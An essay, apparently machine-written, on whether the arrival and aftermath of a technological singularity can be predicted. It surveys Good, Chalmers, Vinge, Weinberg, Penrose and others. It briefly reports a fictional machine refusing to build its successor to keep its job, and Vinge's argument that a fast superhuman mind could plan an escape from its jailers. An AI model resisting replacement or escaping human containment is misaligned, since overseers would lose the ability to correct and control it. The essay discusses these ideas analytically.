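# Can humans settle whether a technological singularity will come? The standing of predictions about superintelligence

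## What is being predicted, and the ways a question can be unanswerable

A technological singularity is the transition that superintelligence would bring about. Superintelligence means a machine or other mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed such a transition since the 1950s, and many have predicted when it will happen. They disagree about whether it will happen and whether anybody can find out in advance. Some hold that known science cannot settle the question, and a few suspect that humans cannot answer it at all. Others regard it as an ordinary question about the future, difficult in the same way as long-range economic forecasting, and they give probabilities.

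The question is whether people will ever build minds much cleverer than their own, and whether they can know this before it happens. The answer depends largely on what exactly is being predicted and on what "cannot be answered" means, because writers use both "singularity" and words like "undecidable" in several senses.

### Good's argument and von Neumann's remark

Most later writers build on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

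1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, at a rising rate, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
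5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a stronger claim than his argument supports. The argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, and he had less to say about how engineers would build one. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied with a guess about costs. If engineers could build such a machine at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

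Predicting what a machine could do is also different from predicting what it would do. Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

A harder difficulty concerns the size of the gains. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. A single improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10 and progress stops there. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Good's steps show at most that *k* is greater than zero, but an explosion needs *k* to be at least 1, just as a nuclear chain reaction needs each fission to set off at least one more. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this part of the case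 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's reasoning so that a critic can see which step to reject. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at or above the level of an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. It follows that there will be AI++. Anyone who denies this conclusion must deny either a premise or Chalmers's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be compared.

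The word "singularity" entered the discussion before Good's argument did. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death, and it concerns technology in general rather than intelligent machines.

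### Three claims under one word

Good and Ulam supply three claims that later writers often conflate: that change will become very fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that people cannot foresee what will follow. Ulam's sentence contains the first claim and something close to the third, but not the second. Good makes all three, since he expected his machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

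The senses of "singularity" that Chalmers found in use divide along similar lines. The loose sense is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. The sense he takes as central is Good's intelligence explosion, whatever its speed. A very strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, is that some quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. Chalmers illustrates it with an early argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, and that the designers are computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that this is physically impossible, so the process would have to level off, though possibly far above the human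 range.

Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, maintained that all careful accounts include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He uses "discontinuity" to mean both a turning point in history and a limit to what anyone can foresee. But a person can accept some of these elements and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden includes in his survey, expects acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank their arrival above earlier steps in the growth of complexity, such as the emergence of life.

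Some versions of these predictions contradict one another. Yudkowsky showed this in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), where he sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The school of Accelerating Change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that forecasters can therefore date new inventions, including artificial intelligence, fairly precisely.

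The Event Horizon school, whose advocate is the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. Its strong claim adds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.

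The Intelligence Explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, the prediction is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which is the condition *k* > 1 from above.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, according to which no such description is possible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would leave the old curve once machines took over the design work. These two claims also conflict with each other,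 because if the future after superintelligence were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could predict that intelligence would keep surging until it met physical limits.

So evidence for one kind of singularity can count against another. A century of smooth exponential growth in computing would support the first school's claim but give no particular support to the third's. It also makes little sense to ask whether "the singularity" is predictable without saying which claim is meant, since under one strong claim its timing can be predicted almost to the year, and under another its consequences can't be predicted at all.

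### Arrival and aftermath

Separating two questions clears up much of the confusion. The arrival question is whether, and by when, superintelligence will exist. The aftermath question is what the world would be like once it does.

Good answered both questions in consecutive sentences of his conclusions. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but about the aftermath he wrote only that the change would be unimaginable. These answers are consistent, just as a doctor can be sure that a patient will wake from an anaesthetic within the hour without knowing what the patient will say.

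Conversely, an economist might work out in some detail how wages would behave in a world of superintelligent machines while having no opinion about whether that world will come. Such work is conditional, and if superintelligence never arrives, nobody will compare it with the facts.

### Ways in which a question can lack an answer

Someone who calls a question unanswerable may mean any of at least six things. Examples from outside the debate about superintelligence make the differences easier to see.

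The mildest case is a question that nobody has answered yet. Nobody knew what the far side of the Moon looked like until the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed it in October 1959. It was an ordinary question that people couldn't answer without a spacecraft.

Other questions have a known method that would take too much work to carry out. Chess is a finite game, so searching every line of play from the opening position would show whether White can force a win. But there are something like 10⁴⁴ legal positions, too many to search exhaustively in practice, although a cleverer method could still find the answer.

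A question is unknowable if it has a true answer that no human inquiry could establish. For example, at any given moment 67 million years ago, the number of living tyrannosaurs was either odd or even, but that fact left no trace for any instrument to recover. The inside of a black hole, which Eden uses to explain what writers mean by a singularity's discontinuity, is a less clear case. A black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from behind which no signal can return, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. Somebody who fell in could observe it for a while but could never report back. Whether the inside can be observed therefore depends on where the observer is. Likewise, even if nobody *now* can know what superintelligence would do, people living alongside it might be able to learn.

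In the strict sense, a class of yes-or-no questions is "undecidable" if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. One such class asks whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm answers this correctly for all such equations. Many individual equations are still easy. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 25 has the solution 3 and 4, and *x*² = 2 has none. A single question can never be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which.

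A statement is independent of a set of axioms if those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Euclid assumed, in effect, that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point beside it. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive this from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century they showed that this is impossible, because the other axioms also hold in curved geometries with many parallels. Independence is relative to the chosen axioms, so adding another may settle the matter. If the question is about physical space, people can also investigate it by measurement.

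Finally, a question may be too vague to have an answer. Nobody can say how many mountains Scotland has without choosing a minimum height and a rule for when two nearby summits count as one. More surveying would not settle those choices, because they are about what "mountain" means.

This kind of vagueness already affects debate about the singularity. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), which defined the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed in *Import AI 477* (2026) that the singularity had begun, by which he meant that AI drastically speeds up science and technology until humans struggle to keep pace. Kai Riemer and Sandra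 Peter, two scholars at the University of Sydney, had already denied it in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). Their definition requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. Investigation can settle the factual parts of this disagreement, such as how much AI contributes to building its successors. But Clark could be right about the pace of science while Riemer and Peter are right that no machine meets their definition, so more data would not resolve the disagreement until they agreed on what to look for.

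Forecasters remedy this with a resolution criterion, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that settles whether a forecast came true. Writing one for superintelligence is awkward because "far surpasses" and "nearly all" are vague. Some cases would still be clear. Just as Scotland has mountains on any sensible definition of "mountain", a machine that outdid every specialist in every field by a wide margin would count as superintelligent on any definition quoted here.

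### The logical form of a prediction

Even once the terms are defined, predictions differ in what could show them true or false. If the prediction is that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2045, waiting until then will settle it. The prediction that superintelligence will exist some day has no deadline, so no number of years without superintelligence could refute it, though a single appearance would confirm it. The prediction that superintelligence will never exist is the negation of that one, so a single appearance would refute it and no amount of waiting could confirm it.

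| Prediction | Observation that would confirm it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2045 | Superintelligence appears by then | The date passes without it |
| Some day | Superintelligence appears at any time | None |
| Never | None | Superintelligence appears at any time |
| Within centuries, absent defeaters | Superintelligence appears within the period | The period passes without it and without any defeater |

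The last row simplifies the claim Chalmers defends. By "defeaters" he means anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The qualification is reasonable, but it means the prediction survives if centuries pass without superintelligence and a war has intervened. Chalmers saw this problem and refused to count everything that stops a singularity as a defeater, since that would make the claim close to trivial. His time limit, "within centuries", logically makes this a dated prediction, but nobody now alive can expect to see it fail.

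Probabilities also make forecasts harder to refute. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. None was built, but strictly that does not refute him, because a person who gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening also gives it a 40 per cent chance of not happening.

The entries marked "None" concern only conclusive proof by observation. An undated prediction can be impossible to refute by waiting and still be open to evidence. For example, no amount of waiting could refute "somebody will some day build a perpetual motion machine", which has the same form as "superintelligence will exist some day". Physicists still reject the perpetual motion claim with great confidence because it conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics, which have survived a vast number of tests. Evidence can also support an undated prediction, since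 a steady run of successes can make it more credible long before it comes true.

Writers who think the singularity question can't be resolved often mistake one of these difficulties for another. Some observe, correctly, that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, and conclude that nobody can know whether one will exist. This treats a question we can't answer yet as one we can never answer. Others cite a theorem about undecidable classes of problems to support a claim about one event in history, but strict undecidability can't apply to a single event without a further argument connecting the two. The most tempting mistake is to conclude that we can't predict the arrival of superintelligence because we can't predict what would follow it. If Vinge is right that minds like ours cannot foresee what a superhuman mind would do, that limits how well we can describe the world after superintelligence,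 but we can forecast the date of its arrival as well as we could before. Chalmers records that Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

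## The view that known science cannot settle whether superintelligence will arrive

No known law of nature forbids superintelligence or implies that it will arrive, so known science seems to leave the question open. The dispute also looks different from an ordinary technical one. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mostly about history and philosophy, and much less about the machines. For example, they disagree about whether intelligence is possible without biology.

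In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whether superintelligence arrives depends on what intelligence requires.
2. Scientists have no accepted theory of what intelligence requires.
3. No observation short of building a superintelligent machine would show that engineers can build one.
4. Known science consists of accepted theories and the observations made so far.
5. Known science therefore leaves open whether superintelligence will arrive.

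The argument's conclusion depends on what "show" means. If it means "prove", the conclusion is only that nobody can deduce the answer from current science. Chalmers, who thinks that human-level AI will probably come, nearly accepts this. He writes that while people know so little about the brain and consciousness, he does not regard the matter as "entirely settled". If "show" means "give any reason to believe", the conclusion is that the evidence favours neither answer and that anyone who offers odds is guessing. This second conclusion is more important but harder to defend.

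### Trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. His main example was the effect of very small doses of radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then a two-hundredth of that dose, close to what regulators allowed people to receive each year, raises the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting so small a change with 95 per cent confidence would require about eight billion mice.

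Rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check this estimate directly, somebody would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then would expect only one accident.

Weinberg's remarks on engineering apply most closely to superintelligence. Engineers usually remove doubts about a new design by building a full-scale prototype, as they do with jet engines. They can't do this for something like the Aswan Dam, because the prototype would be as large as the dam. Weinberg concluded that every advancing technology contains some uncertainty that nobody can entirely remove. Superintelligence looks like an extreme case, since only building it would conclusively test whether engineers can do so.

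But a question about an unbuilt machine is not necessarily trans-scientific. Weinberg thought the question of whether engineers could build a rocket engine powerful enough to carry people to the Moon was strictly scientific, and that debate among experts could settle it in principle. This is probably because engineers can calculate thrust from well-understood chemistry and mechanics. Without a theory that good, they have to extrapolate from smaller machines, and how far they can trust the extrapolation varies from case to case.

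The mouse example also shows that evidence can bear strongly on a question it cannot settle. Weinberg mentions indirect experiments suggesting that, at low doses, the effect of X-rays grows with the square of the dose. If so, a two-hundredth of the doubling dose would raise the mutation rate by 0.0025 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. He called these experiments suggestive rather than definitive, but they would still have given a regulator good reason to lower the estimate of harm, perhaps by a factor of as much as 200.

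The journal *Minerva* published Weinberg's article and later a letter in reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*. The letter complained that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The missing theory of intelligence seems to belong in the second group, since nobody has given a reason why research could not supply one.

Science may also never be able to predict what people will choose to do, and the arrival of superintelligence could depend on their choices. Weinberg thought that social scientists could predict the average behaviour of large groups but would always struggle with particular individuals. President Kennedy, for example, had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with Chalmers that a lack of interest is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity,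 although he does not think this very likely. So even a complete theory of intelligence would not by itself settle whether superintelligence will arrive.

### Cognitive closure

A bolder view is that humans could never understand what intelligence requires. This view relies on the concept of cognitive closure, which the philosopher Colin McGinn described in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real. Human brains also evolved, and it would be surprising if they had no blind spots.

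McGinn applied the idea to consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences, and he argued that nobody can discover what that property is. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. When they look at the brain, they see things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement of cells seems to explain why there should be any experience. Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, but they do so to explain what they have observed. Purely physical concepts are enough to explain the physical workings of a brain, so scientists who observe only those workings never have reason to introduce the concept they would need.

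This reasoning does not carry over to intelligence. People can observe intelligence in what a system does, such as finding proofs or designing bridges, and science ordinarily explains what physical systems do. Chalmers explicitly separates intelligence from consciousness by stipulating, for his argument, that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks humans cannot understand the nature of intelligence therefore needs reasons other than McGinn's. Decades of failure to explain intelligence would not be enough, since McGinn thought even the much longer failure to explain consciousness was "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

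McGinn's argument may not succeed even for consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that closure has to come from the limits of a mind. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any observer in our position would share it, however clever. Closure must also put the true theory completely out of reach in principle. In their view, McGinn shows at most that people would never feel they understood the true theory, which doesn't rule out their finding it. Quantum mechanics may be an example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet many admit they have no intuitive picture of what it describes.

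Even if humans really are closed to the theory of intelligence, they could still find out whether superintelligence will arrive, because they could observe its arrival. A monkey that cannot form the concept of an electron can see that a lamp has come on, and people who could never understand how a machine worked could see that it had outdone every specialist in every field. Closure would not stop anyone from building such a machine either, since evolution produced brains without having any concepts. But if nobody managed to build a superintelligence, people might never learn whether one was possible.

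### Whether thought is computable

Some critics argue that machines must fall short because human thought does something no computer can do. The best-known version of this argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system containing a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement that the system cannot prove, called the system's Gödel sentence.

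In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas took this to prove that minds are not machines. Any machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove but that a human can see is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

The usual reply is that a system's Gödel sentence is certain to be true only if the system is consistent. If a human mind is such a system, Gödel's second theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* also describes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that the system a human mind follows might be too complicated for anyone ever to work out its Gödel sentence.

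In a reply to nine critics, the physicist Roger Penrose (1996) restated a subtler argument from his book *Shadows of the Mind*, outlined below.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use.
2. Genuine methods of proof lead only to truths, so F proves only truths.
3. Let F′ be F together with the statement that F captures all human methods. On the supposition, that statement is true, so F′ also proves only truths.
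4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ has a Gödel sentence that is true but that F′ cannot prove.
5. A mathematician has just worked out, from the supposition, that this sentence is true. F′ ought to be able to do the same.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures every human method of proof.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) objected to the assumption that mathematicians know their methods are sound, meaning that the methods prove only truths. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not minds are computers. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument is restricted to statements that a particular computation never halts.

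Other critics doubted that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" conclusions matter, but McDermott found this notion too vague, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

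The logician Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, has since examined the argument in a formal theory of truth and provability that he considers a natural setting for it. He proved that the argument is invalid in this theory, and that nobody can use the theory to prove or refute the claim that no machine can capture the mind's mathematical powers. So the result does not show that the mind is a computer.

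Superintelligence could still arrive even if Penrose were right that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can imitate. Chalmers notes that nothing in the idea of a singularity requires AI to be an ordinary computer, so engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. The arguments from Gödel also concern a very narrow ability. Lucas later wrote that his reasoning shows only that a mind is better than a given machine in one respect, not that it is uniformly better. A machine could surpass the best humans in nearly all intellectual work and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

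A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules with unlimited time and memory. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made the more general supposition that human minds are more powerful than any such machine, perhaps like an abstract device that can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. They also supposed that artificial intelligence, and the process by which people create it, involve only ordinary computation. It follows mathematically that AI can never reach the human level. Since these suppositions are consistent with one another, nobody can be certain that human-level AI will come.

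Michael Anissimov, a writer on the future of technology, replied that there is no good basis for the supposition about human minds. He thought decades of cognitive science and a preference for simple explanations favour the view that the brain works like a massively parallel Turing machine. He added that claims of human uniqueness, such as the belief that humans are separate from the animal kingdom, have a poor record. He also appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. On this argument, ordinary computers can have intelligence if it is a bundle of algorithms.

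Bringsjord's conclusion is correct but weak, because a consistent story is enough to defeat a claim of certainty. It is also consistent to suppose that gravity will reverse tomorrow, but nobody plans for that. Anissimov's appeal to the Church-Turing thesis is also weak, because it assumes that intelligence consists of algorithms, which Bringsjord's supposition denies. Physics supports Anissimov's side better. Hutter notes that modern physics raises severe barriers to performing infinitely many computations in a finite time. He assumes without argument that everything in nature is computable, but adds that this assumption is "seldom essential" to his conclusions about superintelligence.

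Hidden powers of this kind may also matter less than they seem to. Everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, and for any finite output, there is a Turing machine that could produce it. Lucas answered a similar objection by saying that what counts is what a mind could do in principle. That may be a fair reply in a debate about the nature of minds, but whether a machine can do the work of scientists and engineers depends on what people actually accomplish, which is finite.

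More recent doubts concern digital machines. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, warns against assuming that digital computation can reproduce anything a brain does. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so a simulation that rounds its numbers soon diverges from the system it models. This makes it hard to predict what a particular brain will do next, but it is a much smaller obstacle to making a machine with similar abilities. Similarly, a computer model can produce realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris a month from now.

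### What brains show

The simplest reason to think human-level intelligence is physically possible is that brains are physical objects and have it. Chalmers develops this argument in two ways.

His emulation argument begins with the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. The next premise is that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be artificial intelligence, so he concludes that there will be human-level AI unless defeaters prevent it.

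A critic can deny that the brain is a machine, that people will ever be able to emulate it, or that an emulation would be intelligent. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave just as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical that nobody could copy helps to control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not claim to have refuted it.

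A perfect emulation would only be as intelligent as the brain it copied. Chalmers argues that AI will go further because people will eventually produce it by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an example, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Someone who accepts human-level AI but rejects anything beyond it has to hold that humans happen to be at, or very near, the limit of the intelligence that is possible or that people can build.

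Biology gives some reason to doubt that humans are at the limit of possible intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that greater intelligence often has drawbacks, such as higher energy consumption and slower maturation, so natural selection favors it only when the benefits outweigh them. It would be a strange coincidence if a mind shaped by this tradeoff were also the most intelligent that physics allows.

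In Chalmers's evolutionary argument, a blind process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

This argument has a weakness. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution produced it. We therefore can't straightforwardly infer from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or extraordinarily hard to evolve. Philosophers disagree about how to reason here, and Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of the argument depends on who is right. On one common approach, people should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers like themselves,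 and this supports easy evolution with almost no need for fossil evidence.

The details of evolutionary history matter more on other approaches. For example, the cleverness of crows and octopuses is informative because humans could have existed without it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve. But it rules out many specific ways this could be true, and they think it should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

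Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of activity in animal nervous systems in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, their speed would increase by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century, and a similar increase in supercomputer speed would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could leave out the many parts of evolution unrelated to intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. So we can infer from evolution that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but much less about how soon anybody could build it.

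### Building without a theory

Scientists have no accepted theory of what intelligence requires, and they do not agree on how to measure it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why she thinks AI does not reason as humans do and discusses how researchers could measure machine cognition better.

But engineers have often managed without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Weinberg regarded this as normal in engineering, where people with deadlines and budgets have to decide using whatever data they have.

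Artificial intelligence has developed in the same way. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* convinced many readers, including him, that the secret of intelligence had a lot to do with self-reference. Penrose agreed in *The Emperor's New Mind* that self-reference was important, and concluded that AI could never work. Engineers then built capable systems without putting in any self-reference. These systems can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, an ability Aaronson describes as a by-product.

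The lack of a theory makes it harder to say when something will work. Newcomen's contemporaries could not have calculated how efficient steam engines could become, and nobody today can calculate how much more capable current methods will make AI. Karl Popper argued, on related grounds, that we cannot predict the course of history because we cannot foresee future knowledge.

### Which doubts current machines have answered

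The claim that no observation short of success could tell us anything was easier to believe when computers could do very little. In September 2026, Aaronson wrote that AIs outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge. This contradicts the view that digital computers could never do most kinds of intellectual work, or would first need a special component for self-reference or some exotic physics. It does not refute Penrose's logical argument from Gödel's theorem, which concerns all of human mathematical insight. But it makes that argument much less important in practice, because the ability he says machines lack has not stopped them from doing the tasks that people care about.

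A machine that outperforms most people at most well-defined tasks may still not far surpass the best people at nearly all of them, and much valuable work is hard to define. Some critics ask a different question. In a book reviewed in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (Sandle, 2026), the computer scientist Peter Denning asks which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation. An answer might show that machines will always differ from people in important ways, but it would count against superintelligence only if machines needed those parts of intelligence to do intellectual work well.

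A partial success can bear on the question without settling it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that computers lack some essential ingredient of intelligence. Computers then pass a test that they had a 30 per cent chance of passing if the ingredient was missing and a 90 per cent chance if nothing essential was missing. The second possibility is now three times as likely as the first, so this person's credence, or degree of belief, that nothing essential is missing should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

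How much the credence should rise depends on the quality of the test, which is why Mitchell's concern about measurement matters. If computers could have passed by memorising the answers, their chance of passing without the ingredient might have been 80 per cent, and the credence should rise only to about 53 per cent, because a pass would still be evidence, but much weaker evidence.

The argument from known science is sound insofar as nobody can derive the arrival of superintelligence from known laws, the way astronomers derive the date of an eclipse. But it doesn't follow that there is no evidence either way. Seismologists can't calculate when the next great earthquake will strike near Tokyo, but they have strong reasons to expect one there sooner than in Paris.

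## Whether anything can be known about the world after superintelligence

Vernor Vinge expected superintelligence soon but doubted that anyone could say what would follow. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our old models must be discarded". If he was right about the models, people may have no way to know in advance what the world will be like after superintelligence.

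### The opaque wall

People predict what societies will do by using models of human behaviour, such as economic theories or common sense. Vinge argued that these models would fail once minds greater than ours drove events. He compared the change with the evolution of human thought. Natural selection solves a problem by trying solutions on living animals, which takes many generations. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to simulate results faster still, and the new era to differ from the human past as much as people differ from the lower animals.

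Vinge's case rested on the quality of a superhuman mind as well as its speed. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that simply runs faster. People can reason fairly well about such a mind, as Vinge did when he argued that nobody could keep one locked up. A mind that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have a year to plan its escape for every half-minute that passed outside. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Humans might be equally unable to work out what a strongly superhuman mind would do, however long they thought.

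As evidence, Vinge pointed to science-fiction writers, who try to tell specific stories about everything technology may do. They had once been able to set their strangest futures millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had the same difficulty. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

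But a novelist needs far more detail than a forecaster does, because the novelist has to invent specific things that a superhuman character would think and do. An economist, by contrast, can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of bread without knowing what anyone will say in the bakery.

Vinge also treated the world after superintelligence as partly knowable. He wrote that "our best guesses" about it would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and some guesses can be better than others only if people know something about the subject. He thought human extinction was possible, and that a world run by greater minds would still have plenty of uses for machines about as clever as people.

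### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson collected the most direct debate about this claim in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then continued for two weeks in September 1998 on a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a much stronger claim than it looks. It means that people know little about the world after the singularity and also that they cannot find out. Anyone who claims this needs an argument about the limits of inquiry, not just a list of failed attempts at prediction.

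Bostrom added that if the claim were true, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because we could not predict how our actions would affect the world afterwards. This is a reason to hope that the claim is false, but not evidence that it is. Bostrom's conclusion also goes slightly too far, because people who knew nothing about the aftermath would still have to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, and they might reasonably prefer a world they understand.

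Bostrom then offered some predictions, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) later quoted in *Unpredictability of AI*. One was that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of light speed. It would probably do so because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. Nobody has seen signs of such an expansion from another civilisation, but this may only mean that superintelligences are very rare. Vinge thought the self-destruction of intelligent species would explain this lack of signs better than their passing through a singularity.

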